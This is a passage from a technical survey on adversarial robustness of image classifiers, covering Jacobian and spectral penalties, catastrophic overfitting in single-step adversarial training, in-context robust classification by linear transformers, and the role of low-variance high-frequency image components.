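Weight decay and the global spectral penalty that Yoshida and Miyato proposed also limit a network's sensitivity, but neither penalty depends on the input. The spectral penalty shrinks the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix. The product of these norms is an upper bound on the spectral norm of J(x) at every x, though often a loose one. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together the layers leave positive inputs unchanged, so the true norm for those inputs is 1.

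A global penalty also restricts the network where there are no data. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier that is nearly constant around each class and changes sharply in the empty space between classes. A global penalty would discourage this sharp change, unlike a penalty on J(x) at the training examples. At each example, this local penalty still covers every direction, including those in which the data hardly vary. The ridge term in the Gaussian model also covers every direction, and there the local and global penalties are equivalent because a linear classifier has the same Jacobian everywhere.

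Roth and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network. For the ℓ2 attacks they chose a budget of 1.75, the smallest at which a ten-step attack fooled the standard network on almost every image. They then tuned each penalty to give the network roughly the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one.

| Training method | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% |
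| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 83.6% |
| Spectral penalty at the data | 84.6% |
| Global spectral penalty | 81.5% |

Adversarial training and the local penalty, which is applied at the data, produced equally robust networks over a range of attack strengths. The global penalty added hardly any robustness and lowered clean accuracy by 12 percentage points. Adversarial training and the local penalty also greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, measured at 200 test images and at attacked versions of them, while the global penalty left them almost unchanged. A larger network gave similar results, with a clean accuracy of 91.8% after adversarial training and 91.3% with the local penalty. Both methods also enlarged the cells around test images but not around random points in the input space.

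The close agreement may owe something to how they computed the penalty. Roth and colleagues describe two versions, one that penalises the singular value itself and one that uses power iteration to find the direction v and then penalises

‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖².

They found the second version slightly more stable, and their listed settings for the penalty include ε = 1.75, so they probably used that version. It runs the network on an image perturbed by the full budget, which makes it very similar to adversarial training.

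Tsyganov and colleagues tested penalties that use only derivatives at the original image. On CIFAR-100, penalizing the sum of squared Jacobian entries raised accuracy under a weak two-step attack from 11.7% to 13.3%. Their own penalty, on the largest ℓ2 norm of the logits' derivatives with respect to any single input value, raised it to 14.5%. On small ImageNet images, a spectral penalty gave no improvement. These results do not contradict those of Roth and colleagues, because the older penalties left clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 almost unchanged and so may have been too weak. In the running example, a ridge term of 0.005 barely changes the clean error, but an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 still succeeds 51% of the time.

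### Slope and curvature

Outside the theorem's conditions, a penalty on derivatives can miss part of the damage. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at x, with the label fixed. The loss under attack is at most

ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + γ,

where γ is the largest gap between ℓ(x + δ) and its linear approximation ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x) for any δ within the budget. If the loss is linear there, γ is zero. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) proposes penalising both γ and the slope of the loss along the perturbation with the largest gap. Finding this perturbation requires an inner search, but one with far fewer steps than adversarial training normally uses.

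The gap can be large even for a linear classifier, because the loss is a curved function of the score. In the running example, the standard weights (2, 30) give the centre of class +1 a score of 13, where the logistic loss is about 0.000002 and its slope is equally small. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.5 lowers the score to −2.03 and raises the loss to 2.16, but the linear approximation predicts a loss of about 0.00004. A penalty on the gradient of the loss would be almost zero at this input. A penalty on the gradient of the score would not, because that gradient has length about 30 everywhere.

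In networks, adversarial training reduces curvature as well as slope. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that it made the loss much closer to linear around the data, and that penalising curvature directly gave similar robustness. Roth and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks stayed nearly linear up to about the budget used in training, while standard networks did not. Training therefore partly produces the linearity that the theorem assumes. At practical budgets, the equivalence describes already robust networks better than the standard network Roth and colleagues started from. It also weakens as the budget grows. For every training method Roth and colleagues tried, larger perturbations were less aligned with the direction the Jacobian amplifies most.

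### When single-step training fails

Taking only one full-size gradient step greatly reduces the computation adversarial training needs. Against ℓ∞ attacks, this step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear over the allowed perturbations.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured local linearity as the average cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget around it. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, the cosine dropped sharply, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to zero, and accuracy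 under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting. The network had learned to classify the points that FGSM reaches but still misclassified other points within the budget. A linear classifier cannot fail in this way, because its score changes at a constant rate along any line.

Roth and colleagues attribute the weakness of single-step training to an incomplete search for the worst perturbation, since one step corresponds to one round of power iteration. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that before single-step training collapsed, the average loss under the multi-step attack was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. One step was nearly enough while the network remained close to linear, so the network's departure from linearity explains the collapse better than the incomplete search does.

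An earlier remedy started each attack from a random point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this helps mainly by making the perturbations shorter, which keeps them where the linear approximation is more accurate. When training was stopped before the collapse, a random start raised robust accuracy from 36.4% to 45.6%, and just shortening the step to 7/255 raised it to 45.4%. Training with random starts still collapsed at a budget of 10/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the two gradients in the cosine measure point in different directions, and it prevented the collapse at larger budgets too.

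Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, took measurements every 100 batches during such a collapse. Within one interval, the cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0, and accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Along this path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting value, while robust accuracy fell by about 70%. Gradient descent on this loss therefore has almost no tendency to undo the collapse.

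Penalising the movement of the logits does not always prevent collapse when the perturbation is computed in a single step. Pan's method penalises ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖², much like the second penalty of Roth and colleagues, and adds a related penalty on each batch as a whole. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed. Pan then reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped more than 8 points below its best level, and none of the four runs collapsed. Their average accuracy was 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Multi-step adversarial training with averaged weights reached 50.49% but took about twice as long.

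In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast adversarial training methods under the same conditions. GradAlign reached 48.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and took 80% as long as multi-step training. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images, reached 50.1% and took 42% as long. ELLE, another penalty on nonlinearity, averaged 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. Under a ten-step attack, ELLE averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the failed run must have looked robust to this weaker attack.

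### Penalising the input gradient instead

The least compute-intensive substitute for adversarial training skips the attack and adds a constant multiple of ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖* to the loss on clean images. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that earlier versions of this idea gave mixed results and did not match multi-step adversarial training.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer on ImageNet. They penalised the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which is the dual norm for ℓ∞ attacks. The table compares their network with an adversarially trained one of the same design, both with a training budget of 4/255.

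| ℓ∞ attack budget | Accuracy with gradient penalty | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| 1/255 | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| 2/255 | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| 4/255 | 51.6% | 56.1% |

Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch. The difference in accuracy widens with the attack budget, as we would expect if the penalty controls the slope of the loss but not its curvature.

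The penalty works only with some kinds of hidden unit. In a second network, which used ReLUs, it gave 6.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 31.6% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy with the penalty was only 16.9%, so training itself had failed. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with GeLUs, a smooth alternative, the penalty gave 30.0% under attack and adversarial training gave 32.6%. They explain that a ReLU network's gradient jumps from one cell to the next, so gradient descent may not be able to reduce a penalty on it. The penalty of Roth and colleagues did work with ReLUs, perhaps because it compared outputs at two separate points and did not require differentiating the Jacobian.

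### Many local problems with shared weights

To first order, an attack of size ε on a network lowers the margin at x by up to ε‖g(x)‖*, where g(x) is the gradient, with respect to the input, of the correct logit minus the largest other logit. This is the linear formula with g(x) in place of w, so the norm used to bound the attack again determines which norm of the gradient matters.

The Gaussian model's solution for w does not carry over to deep networks. In the Gaussian model, a single ridge term τ determines how much of its standard weight each direction keeps under ℓ2 attacks. A network has a different g(x) at every input, and training cannot adjust them separately because they all depend on the same weights. The strength of the penalty also varies between examples, and μ and Σ no longer describe everything that matters about the data. No known formula gives the fraction of each direction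 that a robust network keeps, so researchers have to measure it.

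## Linear transformers that learn the robust Gaussian classifier from examples

The Gaussian model gives a formula for the weights that adversarial training should find in one kind of deep network. Kumano studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network used in current language models. It turns a set of labelled examples into a linear classifier. After adversarial training on many two-class Gaussian problems, it can take ordinary examples of a new problem and produce nearly the robust Bayes classifier without further training.

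### Learning from examples in the input

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input while the network's own parameters stay fixed. Here the input consists of N labelled examples and one unlabelled query, and the network returns a label for the query. The adversary may change the query but not the examples. (Attacks on the examples are a separate problem. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* studies misleading examples and finds that deeper linear transformers resist them better.)

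Each task has two Gaussian classes with means ±Uμ and covariance UΣUᵀ, where U is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. All tasks share μ and Σ, so the clouds have the same shape and separation in every task and differ only in orientation. With the running example's μ = (2, 0.3) and Σ = diag(1, 0.01), the thin axis of the clouds would point in a different direction in each task. No single weight vector could classify well in every task, so the network has to infer the axes from each task's examples.

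A transformer passes information between the items in its input through attention. In each layer, every item receives a weighted sum of the examples, with weights that depend on inner products between the item and each example. The usual softmax attention converts these inner products into positive weights that add up to one, while linear attention uses them directly. With linear attention, and with the query hidden from the examples, the output is linear in the query:

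f(x) = wᵀx,

where w depends only on the examples. The earlier formula for robust error therefore applies, and Kumano can compute the worst perturbation exactly during training.

### One more power of Σ per layer

The rotation U applies to all the vectors alike, so the formulas below omit it. In the simplest arrangement, the first layer fills the query's empty label slot with ξ times the average of yₙxₙᵀx over the examples. With many examples, the average of yₙxₙ is μ, so a single layer gives the rule sign(μᵀx).

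The first layer also changes each example's own label entry, from yₙ to yₙ + ξμᵀxₙ. When the second layer averages these new entries times xₙ, it obtains

μ + ξ(Σ + μμᵀ)μ.

Since μμᵀμ is a multiple of μ, the only new direction is Σμ. A third layer adds Σ²μ, and L layers produce combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σ^(L−1)μ.

The robust Bayes direction, (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, contains an inverse instead of powers. But along an eigenvector with variance s, a combination of powers multiplies the component of μ by a polynomial in s, and this polynomial needs to equal 1/(s + τ) only at the variances that matter. Let r be the number of distinct variances along which μ has a nonzero component. A polynomial with r terms can pass through any r points, so r powers are enough. In the running example r is 2, and for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5

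(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ ≈ 3.79μ − 2.99Σμ,

while the standard classifier is

Σ⁻¹μ = 101μ − 100Σμ.

A two-layer network can represent either rule, and its training determines which one it uses.

Even when the necessary terms are available, a single set of parameters may not be able to combine them correctly. Kumano's construction handles the variances one at a time. Each of the first r − 1 layers sets the correct weight along one eigenvector and removes that component from the inputs, so that later layers cannot change the weight. The last layer sets the remaining weight, so a depth of at least r suffices. The eigenvectors are those of Σ + μμᵀ, which describes both classes pooled together. Using it in place of Σ rescales the robust weights without changing their direction.

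The random rotations make depth useful. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, found this for regression without an adversary. If every task has the same covariance and examples are plentiful, one layer is enough because its parameters can store Σ⁻¹, but that solution fails when the covariance changes. If the covariance rotates from task to task, extra layers reduce the error even with unlimited examples.

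### What pretraining finds

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters on T tasks, and adversarial pretraining does so with the worst perturbation of each query. Kumano proves that if the network has at least r layers and training minimises this loss, its robust error on any new task exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a quantity of order

1/√T + 1/N.

The first term comes from random variation in the sampled tasks. The second comes from estimating μ and Σ from N examples, and it shrinks at the same rate as in Dan and colleagues' bound. The two-term bound has a constant that may depend on the number of features, so it does not give the number of tasks a network would need in practice.

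The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum, which gradient descent might miss. Kumano removes this assumption for two-layer networks with r at most 2, where training adjusts only one matrix in the last layer and the parameters stay bounded. The loss is convex in that matrix, so gradient descent with very small steps reaches the minimum, and stopping at time t adds an error of order 1/t. For clean data, *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had already proved under certain assumptions that gradient descent brings a single-layer transformer to a global optimum.

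Standard pretraining on unlimited tasks and examples leads to Σ⁻¹μ instead. The resulting classifier's robust error stays a fixed amount above the minimum whenever ε is positive and r is at least 2. For rotated copies of the running example and a budget of 0.5, the standard network would misclassify 71% of attacked queries and the adversarially pretrained one 5.5%. Adding layers would not help, since the standard network can already represent the robust rule.

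Robust classification can also require more examples, as Schmidt and colleagues found for ℓ∞ attacks. For ℓ2 attacks, Kumano considers tasks in which μ has a length of about √d, the variances stay within fixed bounds, and the adversary can remove all but a constant amount of that length. When d is large, one example is enough to get close to the best clean error, but getting equally close to the best robust error takes on the order of √d examples. With N examples, sampling noise tilts the weights away from the mean direction by an angle of roughly 1/√N. This moves the boundary about √d/(2N) closer to the class mean, which is small compared with √d but not with the constant distance that remains under attack.

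All of these results require the tasks to share μ and Σ up to rotation. The network can infer the axes from the examples, but coefficients such as 3.79 and −2.99 are fixed in its parameters. If a two-layer network that computes 3.79μ − 2.99Σμ were given a task where the larger variance was 2 instead of 1, the first feature's weight would become 2 × (3.79 − 2 × 2.99) ≈ −4.4, and the rule would misclassify 91% of clean inputs. Kumano leaves tasks with different means or covariances as an open problem.

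### Tests on synthetic tasks

Kumano tested the theory with 100 features. Ten directions have mean shifts from 0.1 to 1 and variances from 0.01 to 10, all different, so r = 10. The other 90 have no class difference. The ℓ2 budget is Kumano's ε of 0.08 times √d, or 0.8, while μ has length 1.96. The formula for the robust Bayes classifier gives a lowest possible robust error of 22.2%.

With 40,000 tasks and 100,000 examples per task, adversarially pretrained ten-layer networks essentially reached this minimum. The cosine between their weights and the robust Bayes direction also approached 1, so they had learned the robust Bayes classifier rather than a different rule with a similar error.

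Two layers did nearly as well as ten. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives a sufficient depth, not a necessary one. The simplest arrangement cannot explain the result, because the best combination of μ and Σμ misclassifies 24.5% of attacked inputs, compared with 29.2% for the mean direction, the only one a single layer can use here. In Kumano's experiment, the layers could also transform the inputs. This lets two layers reach Σ³μ, and combinations up to that power can come within one percentage point of the minimum error.

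Kumano also varied the number of examples, using ten-layer networks pretrained on 1,000 tasks. The table gives the networks' accuracy, averaged over five runs. The last row gives the accuracy of the exact standard and robust rules, calculated from the Gaussian formulas.

| Examples N | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
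| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |
| Exact rule | 99.3% | 5.4% | 94.3% | 77.8% |

With 1,000 examples, the adversarially pretrained networks come within 0.3 points of the exact robust rule on both measures. The standard networks come within a point of the exact standard rule on clean inputs but are far more robust than it is, and their robust accuracy varies widely between runs. The standard networks have not converged to Σ⁻¹μ, much like gradient descent stopped early on the running example. The fixed gap in Kumano's theorem is thus a limit that these networks have not reached, and their gap is smaller.

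### The earlier single-layer result

Kumano's theorem extends a result from *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025), which covers a single layer of linear attention under ℓ∞ attacks. In each pretraining task, one feature equals the label and all the others correlate weakly with the label, much as in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. The feature that equals the label changes from task to task.

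The best parameters can be solved for exactly. Standard pretraining produces a rule that weights every feature equally, while adversarial pretraining with a moderate budget weights each feature roughly in proportion to its mean shift. A weak feature then contributes to the score in proportion to the square of its scale, so an adversary gains less by changing it. Suppose the strong features have a scale of 160/255, the weak ones have a scale of 8/255, and the attack is about the same size as the weak features. Ignoring constant factors, the standard network fails once weak features outnumber strong ones by 20 to 1, and the adversarially pretrained network fails at about 400 to 1.

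Beyond a certain budget, the best single-layer network outputs zero for every input. When there are very many weak features, this threshold is low enough that a different rule, following the largest feature, would still classify every pretraining task correctly.

In this model the vulnerability comes from the number of weak features, not from low variance. Kumano and colleagues minimise the average of −y f(x). This loss does not reward scores that vary less, so nothing in standard pretraining favours dividing by the variance. Their guarantees also concern only the average of y f(x) under attack, which can be positive even when the network misclassifies many inputs, if it classifies others correctly by a wide margin. The later theorem bounds the error itself and compares it with the lowest error any classifier could achieve.

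In the experiments, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 72% on handwritten digits and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose less, from 21% to 34%, and clean accuracy fell from 68% to 64%.

### Softmax transformers on images

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention to distinguish two classes of images using 50 examples of each. None of the test classes appeared in pretraining. The table gives the results for two photograph collections.

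| Collection | Pretraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

On Caltech-256, accuracy under attack rose by nearly 39 points, far more than the variation between runs. Clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points, which is about the size of that variation. So robustness carried over to new classes without further adversarial training, in networks that do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

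These accuracies do not show that the networks compute the Gaussian rule. Kumano compared the network's weights with the robust Bayes direction on the synthetic tasks, but the image results are only accuracies. A softmax network has no single weight vector, though one could compare its input gradient with the weights of a ridge classifier fitted to the same 100 examples.

The way Kumano prepared the images also allows a simpler explanation. The networks received each photograph as coordinates along 512 principal components, the directions in which the pretraining images vary most, and the adversary changed these coordinates instead of the pixels. Because the components are the same in every task, a network could learn during pretraining which ones an adversary can easily exploit and give them less weight, without inferring anything about variances from the examples. The rotations in the synthetic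 tasks rule out this shortcut.

Each photograph originally had 12,288 pixel values, so the preparation also removed most of the low-variance directions before training. The standard networks were still easy to attack. The remaining components may differ enough in variance for the Gaussian explanation to hold, but the experiment does not test this.

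## Low-variance, high-frequency directions in natural images

The Gaussian account can apply to photographs only if they vary much less in some directions than in others and the low-variance directions help to tell the classes apart. Photographs clearly meet the first condition, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Broad patterns, such as a bright sky above dark ground, therefore vary a lot in strength between images, while patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel hardly vary.

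### Why fine patterns vary so little

The earlier pair of neighbouring pixels, with variance 1 and covariance 0.9, had a variance of 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). In a longer row of pixels, the variance differs more between directions. Suppose the covariance is 0.9² for pixels two steps apart, 0.9³ for three steps, and so on. In a very long row, the pattern in which all pixels brighten together has a variance of 19. The pattern that alternates between brighter and darker pixels has a variance of 0.053, about 360 times smaller.

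The eigenvectors of such a covariance matrix are waves because the matrix is translation invariant, meaning that the covariance of two pixels depends on how far apart they are and not on where they lie in the image. *Spectral Networks and Locally Connected Networks on Graphs* (2013) uses this property to explain why the principal components of images run from broad waves (low spatial frequency) to fine ones (high spatial frequency). *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) points out that the principal components match waves exactly only in the limit of large images.

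The power of natural images, meaning their variance along a wave, falls as frequency rises, a finding that *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) traces to 1987. In *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022), a plot of power against frequency for 12,000 patches of natural scenes had a slope close to −2 on logarithmic axes, so doubling the frequency divides the variance by about four. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) notes that individual pixels have similar variances across the whole image, so checking one pixel at a time would not show this pattern.

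On a two-dimensional grid, the number of waves below a given frequency grows with the square of that frequency. If power is also inversely proportional to the square of frequency, the j-th largest eigenvalue should be roughly proportional to 1/j. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) fitted a slightly steeper decay, j^(−1.29), to the first 100 eigenvalues of CIFAR-10, which makes the hundredth about 380 times smaller than the first. The remaining eigenvalues fall faster. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) report a condition number above a million for every dataset they studied, including CIFAR-10.

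### Label information in the low-variance components

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) tested the second condition directly. They kept only some of the 3,072 principal components of CIFAR-10 images, turned the result back into images and trained ordinary convolutional networks on those images. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy |
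|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513–3,072 | about 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | about 74% | 86% |

The low-variance components therefore contain a lot of information about the label, but an adversary can easily change them. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the total variance is about 190. The last 1,024 components account for only about 0.04 of that 190, and a typical image's projection onto them has an ℓ2 length of about 0.2. The standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is enough to replace that projection with another image's. Prach and Lampert used a smaller budget of 36/255, or 0.14. Two typical images lie about 0.28 apart in these components, so even this budget is enough to move both to the midpoint. Accordingly, they found that robust classification from the last 1,024 components failed even on the training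 images.

They explain the low accuracy of robust networks differently from the Gaussian model. They construct a problem in which many features are randomly +1 or −1 and an arbitrary function of them determines the label. One further feature, of tiny size, has the same sign as the label. A standard learner can use the tiny feature, but a robust learner must learn the arbitrary function, which takes a number of examples exponential in the number of features, even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. In the Gaussian model, robustness can reduce accuracy even with unlimited data.

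CIFAR-10 shows some signs of the data shortage that Prach and Lampert describe. Networks trained on the first 16 components fitted at least 99% of the training images but classified only 43% of new ones correctly. When the data contained components 1–16 and 513–3,072, standard training gave 86% accuracy, while robust training gave only 35% under attack. Doubling the number of complete training images raised the guaranteed accuracy under attack by about five percentage points.

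Frequency filters give similar results on ImageNet. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that networks trained and tested on images with most low frequencies removed exceeded 50% accuracy, even though the images looked almost blank to people. Ramesh and colleagues reached 65% with a single band of high frequencies. They also found that different random samples of CIFAR-10 images have similar low-variance components, so these components are not just sampling noise.

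### Whether ordinary networks use this information

A network trained on complete images may not use information that another network can extract from filtered ones. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 test images into low- and high-frequency parts and gave each part to a network trained on complete images. In the eight examples they show, the network correctly labelled the high-frequency part, which people can barely see, and mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks nearly identical to the original. Because they selected these examples, the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

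They also trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies and tested them on complete images. Networks trained on low frequencies classified 62% to 77% of the images correctly, depending on the cut-off, while those trained on high frequencies classified only 9% to 20% correctly. This does not contradict the results of Yin and colleagues, who filtered the test images too. Complete images contain strong low frequencies, which were absent from the training images of the high-frequency networks.

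Removing frequencies from only the test images gives conflicting results. When Ramesh and colleagues removed the low frequencies, the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network fell to 0.1%, the level of guessing. They conclude that trained networks mostly ignore low-variance components. But when Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell from 93% to 27% in one network and from 89% to 61% in another (*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, 2020). Networks may fail in both tests simply because filtered images are unfamiliar, so neither test isolates the information a network uses on ordinary images.

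### Goh's analysis of linear features

For a linear feature, we can calculate both its usefulness and its fragility. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, follows Ilyas and colleagues in scaling every feature to have mean zero and variance 1. A linear feature with weights a is then

f(x) = aᵀx / √(aᵀSa),

where S is the covariance of both classes together, equal to Σ + μμᵀ in the Gaussian model. Usefulness is again the correlation with the label, E[y f(x)], and the worst perturbation lowers y f(x) by the same amount for every input:

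robust usefulness = E[y f(x)] − ε‖a‖* / √(aᵀSa).

In the running example, the first feature has a usefulness of 2/√5 = 0.89 and the second 0.3/√0.1 = 0.95. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 subtracts 0.22 from the first and 1.58 from the second, leaving 0.67 and −0.63. The penalty is larger for the second feature because its variance is smaller. As before, the variance doesn't affect the sign of the result, which is positive only when aᵀμ exceeds ε‖a‖*.

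Goh plotted usefulness against robustness for the principal components of CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. High-frequency components were both less robust and less useful, and no single component was clearly useful but non-robust. Goh then constructed useful, non-robust features in two ways.

One construction adds many fragile components, each signed to correlate positively with the label. Suppose 400 principal components have the same variance and each has a correlation of 0.03 with the label. Principal components are uncorrelated with one another, so their sum has a correlation of 0.03 × √400 = 0.6 with the label, which makes it 20 times as useful as each component. The ℓ2 penalty stays the same because ‖a‖ and √(aᵀSa) both grow by a factor of 20. Fisher's rule also combines many weak components, so the absence of useful, fragile components from Goh's plot is not evidence against the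 Gaussian account.

The other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. If the second feature of the running example had no mean shift, the weights (0.05, 1) would still give a feature with a usefulness of 0.67 and a robust usefulness of −2.67 at a budget of 0.5. This feature counts as useful and non-robust, although its fragile part contains no information about the label and Fisher's rule would give that part zero weight.

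Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this case but reply that it cannot explain their experiment with perturbed, wrongly labelled images. Perturbing a mixed feature would mainly change its useless part. The useful part would still match the original class, so a network trained on the new labels would learn the wrong association and fail on ordinary images, but their networks did not fail.

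### Sensitivity before and after adversarial training

Yin and colleagues measured how networks respond to each frequency by adding a single wave of ℓ2 norm 4 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, recording the error, and repeating this for every wave. A standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest ones.

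Waves of equal length differ greatly in size relative to the data's spread. A length of 4 is about 1.4 standard deviations along a typical direction among the first 16 principal components, and over 500 along a typical direction among the last 1,024. A classifier could fail at such distances even if it gave these fine patterns little weight.

The networks' accuracy on realistic corruptions showed a related pattern. The table includes a network trained on images with random noise. In the Gaussian model, this kind of training leads to the same family of rules as ℓ2 adversarial training.

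| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard | Adversarial training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% | 91.7% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |
| Low or high contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% |

Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog images by nearly twice as much as on clean images. It lowered accuracy on images with changed contrast by less than on clean images, so the contrast result adds little evidence about adversarial training. Training with noise gives clearer evidence, since it lowered accuracy by 25 points on images with changed contrast and by less than 3 on clean images.

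The same trade-off occurs in the running example. If a corruption shifts every input by 1 along the high-variance first feature, toward the other class, the standard rule's error rises from 0.016% to 0.11%. The error of the best rule for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rises from 1.4% to 11%, because that rule discards most of the second feature's contribution.

Frequency does not explain every result. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same power spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but cannot ignore low ones, which carry most of an image's content.

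### Distance to the boundary by frequency

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured a network's fragility in each frequency band by the ℓ2 norm of the smallest perturbation within that band that changes the network's label. For handwritten digits and ImageNet, this norm was small at low frequencies and large at high ones. For CIFAR-10, it was nearly the same in every band.

To check whether the data cause this pattern, they reversed the order of the frequencies in every image, so that coarse structure became fine structure, and trained new networks. For digits and ImageNet, the pattern of distances roughly reversed too. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed was almost insensitive to those frequencies, yet it classified 89.7% of unfiltered test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the standard network.

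The Gaussian model has a formula for these distances. Along an eigenvector with variance s and mean shift a, the standard rule's boundary lies at a distance of

M²s/|a|

from a class centre, where M is the Mahalanobis length of μ. The distances in the running example are 6.5 along the first feature and 0.43 along the second. Low variance shortens the distance, but a small mean shift lengthens it. Nearly equal distances, as in CIFAR-10, would mean that the mean shift falls in proportion to the variance. Each component's usefulness, which depends on |a|/√s, would then fall with frequency, as Goh found.

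Such a rule would give all components similar weights, so an ℓ2 attack would spread evenly over them. Components 513 to 3,072 would receive 83% of the attack's squared length, although they hold 2% of the variance. Yin and colleagues did find that perturbations against a standard CIFAR-10 network spread evenly across frequencies. After adversarial training, the perturbations shifted toward low frequencies, as we would expect if training adds a ridge term that shrinks the weights on low-variance components most.

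The ridge term can also explain a result that surprised Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, perturbations lay almost entirely at low frequencies, yet the distance to the boundary grew most at high frequencies. Similarly, in the running example, the worst shift against the best rule for a budget of 0.5 is (0.41, 0.29), mostly along the first feature, but the distance to the boundary along the second feature grows from 0.43 to 3.1. However, the distance along the first feature shrinks from 6.5 to 2.2, whereas the adversarially trained networks had larger distances overall.

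High frequencies in handwritten digits contain label information that ordinary networks do not need. A network trained on digits without low frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy, but networks trained on complete digits kept their decision boundaries far from the data in high-frequency directions. A low-variance direction that contains label information is therefore a weakness only if the network uses it.

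### Perturbations follow the dataset

Smoothing the filters in a network's first layer gave little protection against adversarial perturbations when Wang and colleagues tried it. The defence is related to an earlier assumption, held by many researchers, that these perturbations consist of high-frequency noise that a filter could remove. Accuracy under a multi-step ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.03 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training gave 40.3% accuracy under the same attack.

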